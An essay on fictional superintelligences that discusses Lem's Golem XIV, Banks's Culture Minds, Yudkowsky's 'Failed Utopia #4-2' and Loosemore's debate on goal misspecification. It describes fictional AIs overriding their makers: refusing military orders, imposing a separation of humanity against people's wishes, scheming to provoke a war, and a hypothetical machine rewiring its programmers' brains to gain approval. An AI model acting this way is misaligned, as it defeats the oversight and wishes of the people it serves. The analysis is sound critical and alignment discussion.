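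In the 2025 essay excerpted on (Roughly) Daily, Chiang writes that superintelligence beyond the Singularity "imposes a limit on the kind of narratives one can tell". He stays within that limit in "The Evolution of Human Science" but tries to get past it in "Understand".

### The people around Golem

In *Imaginary Magnitude*, Lem presents *Golem XIV* as a volume published in 2047. According to Bereś (2015) in *Potwór z Massachusetts*, the first version appeared in 1973 and contained only one of the lectures. Lem later added a second lecture and a long afterword, and the English translation includes both.

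In the story, the United States spends 276 billion dollars on computers meant to plan its wars. Golem XIV, the last of its series, announces that it has no interest in military doctrine or in America's position in the world, and it doesn't change its mind when the army threatens to dismantle it. The Pentagon eventually lends it to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where it gives lectures.

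Lem frames these lectures with texts by fictional humans. Irving Creve, a scientist who works with Golem, writes an admiring foreword, a retired general writes a bad-tempered introduction, and Creve's former colleague Richard Popp writes the afterword. A sheet of rules for newcomers, reprinted on the website Lem.pl as *Instructions*, warns that Golem may ignore their questions or end a session without explanation. Lights in the conference room show how much of Golem is taking part, usually between a hundredth and a tenth.

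Readers learn about Golem's most impressive feats from human characters. Creve says that it can model a person's mind and predict what that person will say long afterward, and that it has correctly predicted discoveries by unknown young scientists. Golem's own lectures contain nothing comparable. Vinge used hearsay about his Powers in much the same way, but Lem also has Golem speak for itself.

The documents give slightly inconsistent accounts of Golem's speed. Creve puts it at up to 400,000 times a person's, while the figure in the rules for newcomers is over a million. According to the rules, Golem can also compose an hour's talk in a few seconds. At a million times human speed, an hour's work takes less than four thousandths of a second, so the figures fit only if about a thousandth of Golem is working on the talk, which is the lowest reading on the lights. Lem may have been making fun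 of official paperwork, or he may not have done the sum. The inconsistency hardly matters, because the fictional authors are human and can make mistakes.

### A symphony on a comb

Golem repeatedly tells its listeners that it is simplifying. In the first lecture it apologises for its images and parables, which it says people need and it doesn't. By the end it admits that it couldn't fit its proofs into human language, so it has asserted its conclusions without them. In the second lecture it says that "a symphony cannot be played on a comb" and explains that it adopted its preacher's style to reach a mixed audience.

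Borkowski, in *Sztuczna inteligencja a problem języka i tekstu*, asks whether Lem chose the lecture and the sermon because they were the best of the imperfect forms available. The sermon suits Lem because people don't expect a preacher to prove his claims, so Golem's missing proofs seem less odd than they would in a scientific paper.

Creve compares Golem to a trained elephant that has to be careful not to hurt people while playing. In Golem's early days at MIT, its talk would suddenly become too hard for anyone to follow, and the staff called this its "escape". It has since learned to hold back.

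A second computer, Honest Annie, does not speak, so Lem never has to write a word for it. Annie stopped answering its builders after nine months of education. Golem has made some contact with it, though not in any human language, and was disappointed. Some of Creve's colleagues rank people, Golem and Annie as three ascending levels of intellect. Popp believes that when terrorists tried to destroy the machines, Annie stopped them much as a person swats flies.

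Golem explains such silence by saying that when the gap between two minds is wide enough, the stronger can't tell the weaker anything that the stronger considers important. It prefers to say nothing because it knows how much a simplification would destroy. Golem speaks from experience, having waited in vain for Annie to enlighten it.

Elsewhere in *Imaginary Magnitude*, Lem makes a joke of the same problem. A sample from a future encyclopedia describes "metalangs", languages above the human level. It includes a nonsensical-looking sentence in the metalang Golem mostly uses, with a note that a translation would take about 135 years to speak. That is more than ten billion words at 150 words a minute, day and night. Lem adds that coining shorter terms wouldn't help, because people would have to understand the long version before they could shorten it. This is a serious difficulty for anyone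 who, like Deutsch, thinks people could understand whatever a superintelligence understands.

The encyclopedia contradicts itself on whether Deutsch is right. Its entry on future languages says that any sentence can in principle be translated, given enough time, but another entry says that part of what it calls the Golem paradox can never be translated into any human language.

### The talking-down defence

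Golem's remarks suggest a way round Vinge's law:

1. A superhuman speaker who wants people to understand has to say things they can follow.
2. If people can follow a speech, a person could have written it.
3. So a human author can write the speech.

Golem is addressing humans, which explains why it uses human words and familiar examples, and why its arguments come in steps small enough for people to follow. The same explanation doesn't work for Leon, who isn't addressing anyone in particular and narrates up to the moment of his death. Readers therefore have to take "Understand" as his actual thoughts, put into a language that he considers unfit for thinking.

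The defence is weakest at step 2, because people can understand many things that nobody has thought of. AlphaZero's bishop move, which a grandmaster missed, is an example. If AlphaZero could have given him one sentence of advice, the words would have been simple, but choosing the advice would still have taken superhuman skill at chess. An author writing a superhuman character's lines has to choose among everything people could understand, and that choice is as hard as any other superhuman choice.

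How much Golem can convey also depends on who is listening. It talks to some of the best scientists in the world, who can study the transcripts for years. They could follow far more than Lem could invent, including many short proofs that no one has discovered. Lem seems to have seen the problem. Golem keeps its technical manner for audiences of specialists, and Creve explains that most of the roughly 6,700 pages of transcripts are too difficult for general publication, so the book prints only the talks that an essayist could write.

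Popp offers a better reason for Golem's restraint. He recalls Golem teaching that knowledge is useless when it arrives too early, because students see only that it conflicts with what they already believe. Alchemists given quantum mechanics wouldn't have built a reactor. This limits what a superhuman speaker could usefully say to people. But an alchemist with a patient teacher might make progress, and Golem has been teaching for six years by its last lecture.

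One moment in that lecture shows how awkward the choice of words can be. Golem notices its audience fidgeting, concludes that it has been too brief, and starts again more slowly. A mind that can predict what people will think should have got the pace right the first time. Creve says that Golem rarely uses this ability, and the restart could be for show. But a human lecturer would have done the same, which is probably why Lem wrote it.

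Lem anticipates many objections of this kind in the book itself. Popp reports that critics found the last lecture badly constructed, with too much detail at the start and too little at the end. He replies that Golem was partly speaking to Creve alone, and that the speech was a farewell and possibly a joke. The reply is ingenious, but it could be used to defend the lecture even if the lecture were bad.

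Other people in the story believe that programmers at MIT secretly write everything Golem says. Outside the story, Lem wrote it. Golem refuses to perform miracles to prove them wrong because people would explain those away too. A short proof of a famous conjecture would have been much harder to explain away. According to the encyclopedia article *Golem XIV*, Creve had also hoped to add the answers to yes-or-no questions to the book, but Lem left them out. Those would have been much harder to explain away too. One correct answer could be a lucky guess, but somebody who guessed at twenty would get them all right only about once in a million tries.

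Whether Golem speaks well also depends on what it wants. If it wanted to win people over, it failed, since some of them tried to blow it up. But Creve says it has no interest in power or practical science and shares only curiosity with people. We can be confident about a stronger mind when we know its goal, but readers don't know what Golem hopes to achieve by lecturing, so they have little to judge the lectures by.

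### Whose thoughts are they?

Some of Golem's ideas are very good. It asks why people can hear a leaf fall but not the blood moving in their own bodies, and answers that animals gained no evolutionary advantage from sensing damage they couldn't repair. It describes human culture as an invention that works only as long as its inventors don't realise they made it up. Readers can follow such arguments, dispute them and learn from them, but Chiang doesn't give them that opportunity with Leon's gestalts.

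In *Lem's Opinion*, Lem says that Golem's views are generally his own, enlarged as if by a projector. He didn't share Golem's contempt for human emotion, and he never seriously proposed, as Golem does, that people should leave their humanity behind. He did claim as his own Golem's theory that living things exist to copy their genetic code, and pointed out that he had published it three years before Richard Dawkins made the idea famous. That is impressive, but it only puts Golem at the level of a very clever man.

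Lem also wanted Golem to think about subjects that "slightly went over the boundary of human thought". It probably comes closest at the end of the last lecture, where it says that older civilisations have spent millions of years on "cognitive collaptic astroengineering", whose side effects astronomers mistake for natural explosions. Popp takes this to involve leaving the universe to understand it. Golem doesn't explain how anyone would do that or what they would find, so here Lem, like Chiang, only reports that an insight exists.

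### The unknowability thesis

Lem had other reasons to doubt that a writer could do more. The American critic Fredric Jameson titled a chapter of *Archaeologies of the Future*, his study of utopias and science fiction, "The Unknowability Thesis". Jameson (2023) explains the idea in a later essay, *Stanisław Lem and the Question of Aliens*. He writes that one of Lem's basic themes is that even if alien life existed, people could never understand it or communicate with it. He sorts four of Lem's novels by whether the encounter is aggressive and whether anyone understands anything.

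Jameson's main example is *Solaris* (1961), in which scientists have spent generations studying an ocean that covers a planet. The ocean sends the crew of a research station living copies of people they remember, and nobody finds out why. Most critics take the ocean to represent something utterly foreign to human understanding. Slawkowska-Rode and Slawkowski-Rode (2021), in *Revisiting Solaris*, argue that Lem was trying to show more than that the ocean is unknowable.

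Unlike Vinge's law, the thesis concerns how foreign a mind is, whatever its intelligence. The ocean may not be cleverer than the scientists. An author who believed the thesis would have trouble writing even a stupid alien. In *Archaeologies of the Future*, Jameson similarly argues that when people imagine utopias, they assemble even their wildest inventions from pieces of what they already know. He considers these failures to invent something wholly new useful, because they show people the limits of their imagination.

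The thesis has little support as a claim about real aliens. The scientists in *Solaris* fail because Lem decided they would, and a more hopeful novelist could have let them succeed. Hanson's objection to Vinge, that people might invent the concepts they lack, applies here too. The thesis is stronger as a claim about novelists, and Lem's own account of Golem supports it. He set out to write a mind with no human personality and ended up with an enlarged version of his own opinions.

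Golem is less foreign than the ocean in one respect, because people built it and taught it their language. It can therefore talk to them, though it complains that the language can't express what it most wants to say. Honest Annie had the same sort of education but gave up on communicating with people altogether. If the unknowability thesis is right, Annie is the more realistic of the two, and the only one a human author can write without making it sound human.

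## The Minds of Iain M. Banks: superintelligences as servants and companions

Unlike Lem's Honest Annie, which gave up talking to people, the Minds in the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks's Culture novels talk to them all the time, usually about nothing very important. The Culture is a spacefaring civilisation of humans and machines in which nobody lacks anything. Each of its large ships and artificial worlds has a Mind, a superintelligence that runs it and looks after everybody in it. The novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987, are the best-known example of the butler portrayal, a story in which a mind far above human level spends its time serving people.

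Vinge hid his most powerful minds or kept them at a distance. Banks manages to give his Minds pages of dialogue by showing only a small, rather ordinary part of each.

### Ships with jokes and moods

A Mind chooses its own name, usually a joke. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (Jacobs, 2009) lists some favourite ship names, including *No More Mister Nice Guy* and *You'll Clean That Up Before You Leave*. *Experiencing a Significant Gravitas Shortfall* belongs to a series that apparently began after an outsider complained that the names were too frivolous for such powerful beings. Any witty human could write these names, but they give a Mind a personality and hint that it knows how dangerous it is.

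In *A few notes on The Culture*, an essay on the background to the novels, Banks (1994) writes that the Mind is to the ship as a brain is to a body. The ship doesn't need its crew, and the people aboard have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". Banks told Roberts (2014), who interviewed him for a doctorate on the Culture, that the ship, unlike the one in *Star Trek*, was not there for anyone to command.

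A Mind speaks to its passengers through terminals that everybody carries and through avatars, which are usually human-shaped bodies it controls. *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* (Fetlińska, 2018) describes Amorphia, the avatar of the ship *Sleeper Service*, as gaunt, pale and a head taller than the woman it is talking to, with an uncertain smile. In *Look to Windward* (2000), a Mind runs an Orbital, a ring-shaped world with billions of inhabitants. The Mind's avatar gossips about people so desperate for concert tickets that they have agreed to go camping with people they can't stand.

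*Excession* (1996) makes the Minds the main characters. A black sphere appears in space and resists every attempt to examine it. A small group of Minds tries to manage the Culture's response, and some of them use the crisis to lure the Affront, a notoriously cruel species, into a war that they hope will end its cruelty. Unscrupulous human diplomats might have devised the same scheme. The Minds also gossip, keep secrets, and feel anger, fear and wounded pride. The talking-down defence can explain how a Mind chats with its passengers, but not how Minds write to each other, because no human is supposed to read those messages.

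Banks can show speed directly, using Niven's method. He spends about three pages of *Excession* on 1.853 seconds of activity by a drone, a small robot of roughly human intelligence. The drone checks its systems, scans its surroundings and still has time to reflect.

When a Mind's thinking is more than just fast, Banks says that it happens elsewhere. When nothing else needs their attention, Minds imagine universes with different physical laws and live in them. They call this Infinite Fun, and Banks describes it as "far beyond the sagacity of the human mind". Readers therefore never see most of a Mind, only the part that makes conversation. Banks adds that a Mind absorbed in Infinite Fun can forget about reality, which is dangerous because it becomes a lump of matter if somebody pulls the plug. That gives it a reason to monitor its ship, but not to look after the passengers.

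Banks also has a way to remove minds that might outgrow all this. Civilisations as advanced as the Culture usually Sublime, or leave the material universe for good, much as humanity may have done in *Marooned in Realtime*. Banks told Roberts that the Culture stays behind because it considers Subliming selfish. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), an essay about the novels, called Subliming "a big literary dodge". Another agreed, and said Banks couldn't write superintelligences because he had only a human brain to run them on.

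### The complaint against butlers

The case against the butler portrayal has three parts:

- Such a mind would not want to serve people.
- Serving people would take almost none of its capacity, so the story leaves out most of what it does.
- The plot needs human agents, whom the superintelligence should not need.

Vinge made the first complaint in his 1993 paper. He quoted the mathematician I. J. Good, who had written in the 1960s that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge replied that rabbits and chimpanzees can't use people as tools, and that people couldn't use a machine of this kind as one either.

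The comparison with rabbits shows that a cleverer creature does not automatically serve a less clever one. But rabbits did not make people or decide what people want. Parents are a better comparison because evolution gave them a strong wish to look after their children. They get up at three in the morning for a newborn baby, though they are far more intelligent than it is. A superintelligence could serve people for a similar reason if its makers gave it the right wishes.

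### Making a mind that wants to serve

The general argument is that intelligence helps a mind get what it wants but doesn't determine what it wants, so a superintelligence could in principle have almost any goal, including other people's comfort. A superintelligence with that goal would also have a reason to keep it, because it could foresee that people would be less comfortable if it stopped caring.

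Banks relies on something like this argument. In his essay, other machines design the Culture's AIs, within broad limits, to want to live, to experience and to understand, and to enjoy their own thoughts. He concedes that real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with us. In *Look to Windward* he adds that AIs keep something of their makers' character. Some civilisations tried to build "perfect" AIs with none of it, and so with no inherited fondness for people. These AIs Sublimed (left the material universe) almost at once rather than rebelling.

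The Minds seem to serve mainly because they find people interesting. Banks doesn't include a wish to serve in his list of their built-in desires. Fetlińska quotes one ship in *Excession* that had a duty to get to know its passengers and became fascinated by them. It treasures its favourites for decades if they stay, writes to them regularly if they leave, and trades stories with other ships about whose careers and romances worked out.

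*The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* (2025), an essay that deliberately reads the books against Banks's intentions, points out that other superintelligences in them don't share the Minds' values. This counts against some readers' idea that the Minds are kind because they are too clever to be anything else, and also against the opposite idea, that a superintelligence would be too clever to serve.

Vinge also objected that any built-in rules strict enough to be effective would make a machine clearly less able than unrestricted ones, and that competition between people would then favour the more dangerous models. This is a serious problem for rules that hold back an unwilling machine, but it matters less for a machine that wants to help, because that machine loses only the effort it spends on people. Vinge's own figures suggest that the effort would be tiny. He imagined a willing slave with a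 thousand times a person's abilities, a dream he called "a wonderful one". The slave could satisfy that person's every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free.

A Mind has far more memory to spare. In *Consider Phlebas* a ship's Mind has a memory of 10^30 bytes. If it had to look after fifty billion people, about the most an Orbital holds, it would have twenty billion gigabytes for each.

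The less a Mind gives up to serve people, the easier it is to believe that it serves them, which answers the first complaint. But it also means that Banks leaves out more of the Mind's life, which strengthens the second. He admits this omission with Infinite Fun, which is about as much as a human author can do. Readers mainly see the Minds when they are serving people, although the Minds spend most of their time on other things.

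In *AGI Will Be Just Like Subservience Except*, the economist Bryan Caplan reviews *Subservience*, a film about a household robot called Alice who turns murderous. Caplan expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do every kind of thinking people can, to use its superhuman abilities to serve its owners, because virtually all customers want that and designers will build it that way. In the film, Alice starts to go wrong after her owner has her delete her memory of *Casablanca* and reboots her, and after his wife remarks that helping people sometimes means ignoring what they say they want. Caplan objects that if this were enough to cause a rampage, rampages would happen constantly, yet millions of other robots in the film go on building skyscrapers and minding children.

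He is probably right about what companies would try to sell. They might not succeed, because a customer can check only how a machine has behaved so far, and checking gets harder as the machine becomes cleverer than the customer. His argument might explain the Minds' distant ancestors but not the Minds themselves, because the Culture has no money or customers, and machines have designed its machines for nearly all its history.

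### Humans devoted to ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer asks what good service would consist of if a superintelligence wanted to serve. He can't give examples of ideas that no human could have, so he imagines humans who have somehow come to do what ants want, as the ants themselves would understand it, and writes seven short memoirs for these humans.

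The first narrator, a human who serves an ant colony, is building a bridge for the ants when someone shouts that there is an anteater. All the humans run to spear it, then go back to work deeply satisfied. Later the ants start dying in large numbers. The humans have never studied disease, because their tasks didn't include it, so they keep building bridges while colonies collapse. Although the humans are perfect butlers, the ants get almost nothing out of human intelligence.

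Giving the humans more initiative can make things worse. In another memoir, they enjoy killing anteaters so much that they cover much of the land with anteater farms, which nobody could explain to an ant. They drop anteaters next to the colonies to spear them, and are sad when the anteaters eat some ants first.

Several memoirs return to the disease, a fungus. In one, the humans may study whatever they like in their spare time but can still help only in the old ways. They identify the fungus, and as the colonies die they have more time to study. Humans who may only give information can't explain infection to an ant. Others may act, but only in ways an ant would recognise, so they steer infected ants away from the colony but never develop an antifungal.

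If the Minds kept all their best thinking for Infinite Fun, they would resemble the humans with a hobby. Banks avoids this by having them use what they know to benefit people in the Culture, who are free of disease and live for centuries. He can show these results without explaining the medicine.

Elsewhere the ants get far more help but notice less of it. Laboratories cover Mars, and humans are spreading through the galaxy to protect one species on one planet from new diseases, meteorites and eventually the ageing Sun. They won't alter the anthill because they consider it sacred. The last narrator is an engineer who has to accelerate some ants to nearly the speed of light. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided that ants would probably want this if they could understand it, though its members disagreed.

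An ant writing a novel about its human servants could describe the bridges and spears they made for it, but not their laboratories on Mars. Similarly, the services that people notice and know how to ask for would look modest even if the Minds were rebuilding the galaxy to provide them. The modest scale of what the Minds do in the novels therefore isn't good evidence against Banks's portrayal of them.

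Conitzer has also found a neat way around Vinge's law. His narrators are much smarter than the creatures they serve but no smarter than he is, so he can write down their thoughts in full. Vinge's examples of rabbits and goldfish also put the reader in the position of the smarter mind. But this method can only show what such a gap in intelligence is like, and its superior minds have human thoughts and satisfactions.

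Conitzer admits that the comparison is strained, since ants and people both evolved, while people would build an AI. He also considers whether a superintelligence might be only somewhat beyond us, so that people could still contribute usefully to its decisions with enough help, but he doubts it. Banks needs something closer to that smaller gap to write conversations between humans and Minds, because his humans can ask a Mind what it is doing and follow at least part of the answer.

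### Why the Minds need agents

Caplan points out that a film about dutiful robots would be dull, so the makers of *Subservience* had to include one that goes wrong. Banks usually sets his plots outside the Culture instead. Jacobs observes that the conflict in all the novels comes from the Culture's dealings with other civilisations. Special Circumstances, a kind of secret service that often employs humans, handles the hardest of these.

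*The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* calls Special Circumstances a sham, because the Minds could make avatars more effective than any of the agents in the books. Banks told Roberts that he invented the Culture to employ a human agent. He was preparing to write *Use of Weapons* and already had a formidable warrior, Zakalwe, whom he wanted on the side of the good guys.

In *Excession*, Banks gives a reason for Minds to use human agents. Minds can search every public database in an instant, but when an inquiry has to stay secret, somebody must do things "the messy way, the physical way". Secrecy is a good reason to stay off the network, but an inconspicuous drone could do that too.

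Readers of *Amputation of Destiny* argued about whether economics could supply a better reason for Minds to use humans. One pointed out that trade can benefit both sides even when one of them is better at making everything. Another replied with an example in which a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets in a year, and a human can make one of either. Together they can produce 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets, but if the human's matter could be used to build a second Mind, the two Minds could produce 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets. The first reader's argument works if the human is there anyway and the Mind's time is scarce. A Mind might well prefer Infinite Fun to a tedious spying mission, but it would still do better to send a purpose-built machine than a person.

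In the essay itself, Yudkowsky is more concerned about what the Minds do to the humans. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. Four children are supposed to be the heroes, but Aslan gathers the army and defeats the witch, and Yudkowsky thinks the plot would make more sense without him. The Minds likewise "usurp the role of main character". The humans need somebody to need them, which the Minds don't, and giving people little jobs that any Mind could instantly do better doesn't help. He suggests keeping superintelligences off the humans' playing field or giving the humans different emotions.

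Yudkowsky was discussing what sort of future people should want, but his point also applies to novels. Vinge's Zones are one way to keep superintelligences out of the action. Banks includes them, and the humans in *Excession* are weaker characters as a result. Fetlińska finds Ulver Seich, a newly recruited agent, utterly irrelevant to the plot, and quotes the critic David Pattie's remark that the Minds play out the main story over the humans' heads.

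One reader defended Banks by recalling that the Culture always has a handful of people who make the right decision every time, and whom the Minds greatly respect. This gives a few humans something important to do, but only by making them superhuman in one respect. Ordinary people have a little more to do because the Minds occasionally misjudge other civilisations. Otherwise, the author must either let humans settle the outcome, which makes the Minds look idle, or let the Minds settle it, which means writing more of their decisions.

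### Why would a Mind be funny?

Whether a superintelligence would serve people is a separate question from whether it would sound like a person. It could be a silent, humourless servant, or it could be charming while plotting against everybody.

In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008), Yudkowsky writes that the "true sin of television SF" is to make minds too human, including those of aliens that viewers aren't meant to like. He compares this to a man putting his chance of winning a lottery at fifty-fifty because he would either win or not, when only one of millions of combinations would win. Similarly, the prediction that aliens won't have a sense of humour sounds daring because every person the listener has met has one. Yudkowsky thinks that only a small fraction of possible minds have a sense of humour, so an alien would probably lack one.

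Carl Shulman commented that useful traits may appear in many kinds of mind, and that humour might be one of them. Rhyme, for example, makes a poem easier to remember for any creature whose memory links words that sound similar, even though it looks like a human quirk. Another reader answered that there are probably many other ways to solve whatever problem humour solves, and that a mind that lived alone would have no use for humour.

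Both sides are talking about minds that arose independently of ours, but the Minds descend distantly from machines that people designed. They keep some of those people's character and live among people for centuries, so a sense of humour is much less surprising in them than in an alien. Yudkowsky's charge seems fairer against the Affront, whose love of cruelty is a very human vice.

A Mind might also choose its manner to suit its audience. It has to put millions of passengers at ease, and a joke and a friendly face would help with that, whatever the Mind was like underneath. This reasonably explains the avatars, but not the Minds' private feelings in *Excession*, where Banks reports undercurrents of fear that no passenger will ever hear about and insists that these are "real emotions".

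Fetlińska argues that the Minds care for people only because of these emotions. If so, Banks couldn't easily make the Minds less human without taking away their reason to serve. The clearest case is the *Sleeper Service*, which agrees to help during a crisis that could end in war only if a man called Genar-Hofoen comes aboard to meet his former lover, Dajeil, who has lived in retreat on the ship for forty years. The ship had allowed the affair to develop and blames itself for how it ended. When Dajeil refuses to see him, the ship's avatar cries out that it brought him all this way just for her, and sits hugging its knees. A reader can take this as guilt or as a performance meant to change her mind, and a perceptive human author could have written the scene to show either.

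## "Failed Utopia #4-2": a superintelligence that makes mistakes

The AI in Yudkowsky's short story "Failed Utopia #4-2" (2009) wants people to be happy, as Banks's Minds do. The Minds mostly let people decide how, but this AI doesn't ask them first, and within minutes nearly all of humanity wants it dead. Yudkowsky meant the AI to fail, but readers also found gaps in its plan that he doesn't seem to have intended. This makes the story useful for asking which mistakes a superintelligence could really make.

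### The plot

Stephen Grass wakes up in a stone cell where things fall too slowly. His scars have faded, and a fingertip he lost long ago is back. A beautiful, weeping woman and a withered figure are with him. The figure tells him a fable about a "wise fool" who raised a genie from infancy. The genie is an AI, and the figure speaks for it. The genie's maker gave it one wish, for people to be happy, and 107 precautions, which include never wanting to lie or to tamper with anybody's mind. It then grew up sooner than its maker expected, in about three hours.

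The AI has concluded that men and women can't make each other as happy as possible unless it alters their minds. So it has sent all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere far away, and created ideal partners for both. The weeping woman is the partner it made for Stephen. She is a conscious person, five minutes old, and is horrified too. Stephen will never age, nobody can kill him, and he can live on cake, but he won't see his wife or daughter for decades. The AI expects that after about a week, humanity will be considerably happier.

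Stephen asks it to die. It answers that 89.8% of people have now made the same request, and that another of the precautions requires it to die when the figure reaches 90%. Then it vanishes, leaving all its changes in place.

### What the AI gets wrong

The AI understands what people want. It tells Stephen that it can predict every argument he will make and knows how people would have wanted it to turn out, "but I was not programmed to care". The mistake was its maker's. He thought the wish for happiness contained all other wishes, and he left people's objections off the list because people can be wrong about what will make them happy.

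The AI may have done well by the standard it was given. Quite a few readers said they would take this world over the present one, and one proposed the word "mehtopia" for a future much better than ours but much worse than it could be. Yudkowsky was a bit shocked, though he admitted he would probably make the swap himself, because people are dying now.

The AI's death is harder to reconcile with its goal. It tells Stephen to be glad it didn't last longer, which suggests it had more plans for making people happy. One reader asked how a mind that could predict every argument had failed to avoid the 90% threshold. Another answered that the precaution was probably just a rule that shuts the AI down, not an outcome it cares about preventing. This explains why it doesn't resist at the end, but not why it let the count get so high while it still had work to do.

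The superintelligence could have kept an eighth of humanity asleep at first, so that no more than 87.5% could ask for its death. The late wakers would then have met neighbours who had had a week to become happier, and presumably fewer of the late wakers would have wanted it dead. Perhaps one of the 107 precautions forbids this. Yudkowsky describes only a handful of them, so he could use the rest to excuse almost any apparent mistake.

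### Whose omissions are they?

Readers argued most about the people the AI doesn't mention. One complained that even a five-year-old would ask "but what about my friends who are girls", a question that neither the AI nor Stephen thinks of. The reader attributed this oversight to Yudkowsky himself and saw in it the unpleasant implication that women matter to men only as partners. Others asked what had happened to gay and bisexual people, and to people who are neither men nor women.

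The story's defenders replied that an AI in a failed utopia is supposed to have a bad plan. They also pointed out that the scene lasts perhaps ten minutes and follows one married man in shock, so Yudkowsky had no natural way to bring in everybody else.

This defence works for friends and family. The AI mentions Stephen's daughter by name and still separates him from her, so it considered family ties and overrode them. It presumably did the same with friendships.

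The plan works less well for gay couples. The AI separates men and women because it considers them a poor match, and the distance stops them from going back to each other. Two married men would both end up on Mars, so the distance wouldn't separate them. One reader suggested that gay people might be on a moon somewhere, but the AI says it sent all the men to the same place as Stephen, and it doesn't want to lie. The plan seems incomplete even by the AI's standards, probably because Yudkowsky didn't think of gay couples.

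Some of the numbers look like oversights too. Children under five made up roughly 9% of the world's population in 2009, so if 89.8% of people had asked for the AI's death, almost everyone older must have done so. One reader found this so implausible that they wondered whether the AI had done something much worse, such as leaving the children to die. Another calculated that Mars would have about 100 people per square kilometre, which is a lot for a society that lives by gathering food. Yudkowsky, who had written the story in one night, replied that he hadn't done that calculation and suggested enlarging Mars with some of Venus's mass.

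### Four kinds of mistake

When a superintelligence in a story does something that looks stupid, there are four possible explanations:

- **It lacked information.** Vinge's Blight let a family escape with a weapon because somebody had secretly built blind spots into it. Any mind can be in this position, however clever it is.
- **The problem was too hard.** No computer could search every possible game of chess, so even a superintelligence would have to play partly by judgement, and could lose to a better player.
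- **It wanted something else.** Yudkowsky's AI broke up Stephen's marriage on purpose. Intelligence doesn't determine what a mind wants, so this is a mistake only from the point of view of people with different goals.
- **The author slipped.** The character wanted to avoid the mistake and should have been able to, but the author never noticed it.

A character's mistake is probably the author's error if an ordinary reader who knew only what the character knew would see it within a minute, and the story gives no reason why the character didn't. The test limits the reader to the character's knowledge because readers often know things that the character has no way to find out.

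The first question sets a minimum standard, because a casual reader shouldn't be able to improve on a superintelligence's plan. But a plan can meet that standard and still have flaws that only an expert would notice.

Authors can also cheat on the second question by inventing an excuse afterwards. An excuse is more convincing if it affects other parts of the story. The AI's unwillingness to lie is a good excuse because it also explains why the AI tells Stephen things that are bound to make him hate it. Yudkowsky thought of the enlarged Mars only after a reader did the calculation, which makes it a poor excuse.

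### The human batteries in *The Matrix*

The Wachowskis' film *The Matrix* (1999) contains a clearer case. Machines have defeated humanity and keep people asleep in pods, dreaming that they live in the late twentieth century. Morpheus, a leader of the human rebels, explains that people blotted out the sky to cut off the machines' solar power, so the machines now run on the heat and electricity of human bodies.

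A sleeping person gives off somewhat less than 100 watts, all of it from food. The machines would get more power by burning the food, and they wouldn't have to run the pods or the dream. Morpheus says that the machines feed the dead to the living, but one body would feed a person for only a few months. He also says that the machines have a form of fusion, so they would hardly need people at all.

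The film explains why the machines need a new source of power but not why they chose such a bad one, so this looks like an author's error. Nothing in the film suggests that Morpheus has misunderstood, though he is only human and could have. The problem would have been easy to fix. In "Goliath", a story that Neil Gaiman wrote to promote the film, the machines use human brains for computing. That may not be a good idea either, but a viewer couldn't refute it in a minute, and it explains why the machines keep people's brains busy.

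### Loosemore's objection

Yudkowsky's AI knows what people want and does something else. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore thinks that many warnings about superintelligence describe a less coherent machine. His main example in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) is a machine told to maximise human pleasure, which puts everybody on a drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's response to rewards. He finds it glaringly inconsistent to suppose that a machine is clever enough to be unstoppable and also believes that benevolence might mean forcing this on people. Most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed it.

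Bill Hibbard had made a similar objection in 2006. Yudkowsky had suggested that an AI built to recognise and produce human smiles might fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard replied that this AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley face from a human face.

Loosemore's fuller argument goes roughly like this:

1. A superintelligence knows that its reasoning can go wrong. Many of its concepts are vague, for example, and it often has to cut a search short.
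2. Its programmers tell it that the dopamine plan is the result of such an error.
3. It carries on regardless, so it must be treating its own conclusions as beyond doubt.
4. This contradicts what it knows about itself.
5. A machine that ignored such evidence now would have been doing so all along, and could never have become superintelligent.

Loosemore added the last step in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the paper. It is a good point about machines that ignore evidence in general, since a mind that never corrected its beliefs would be bad at almost everything.

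But step 3 doesn't follow. A reader of the longer version asked him to imagine programmers who try to define benevolence and end up with a faulty rule, B001. The machine might work out that they wanted a different rule, B002. Why would a machine that exists to maximise B001 then change itself to maximise B002? *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, makes the same point about an AI whose goal is to make people smile. The AI knows what its programmers meant, but knowing this doesn't change its goal.

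The machine can therefore doubt all its conclusions and still go ahead, because its goal isn't one of them. Similarly, people know that the sex drive evolved because it led to children, and they use contraception without contradicting themselves.

Loosemore complained that this reader was only repeating the position he had just refuted. He was writing about machines whose designers had done their best to make them kind, and he meant "benevolence" in the ordinary human sense, not as whatever the code defines it to be. This doesn't really answer the objection, because designers who do their best can still write B001.

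Loosemore also answered the charge that he had simply redefined a superintelligence as something smart enough not to do this. He replied that the charge fails because there are substantive grounds for distinguishing two kinds of machine. In his view, the disasters come from a rigid design that reasons logically from explicit goals. He favours a design in which many weak constraints jointly determine the outcome, somewhat as in a brain. He pointed out that nobody had built a rigid machine with general intelligence, while about seven billion of the other kind, humans, already existed. But many people have understood exactly what others wanted and not cared, so the design doesn't guarantee kindness.

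Loosemore's strongest point is about machines that have to check with their programmers before acting. Yudkowsky had argued that such a machine might rewire the programmers' brains so they would say yes. Loosemore asks why it didn't check with them before rewiring them. He is right that a machine with a real commitment to checking would ask first. But it is hard to build that commitment rather than something close to it. If the machine's goal were to get the programmers' approval, for example, the rewiring would count as a success.

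So Loosemore's objection does apply to fictional machines that believe people were asking for the drip. A superintelligence that makes this mistake is worse than a child at understanding a sentence. The objection doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's AI, which understands Stephen perfectly.

### Why a superintelligence would still make mistakes

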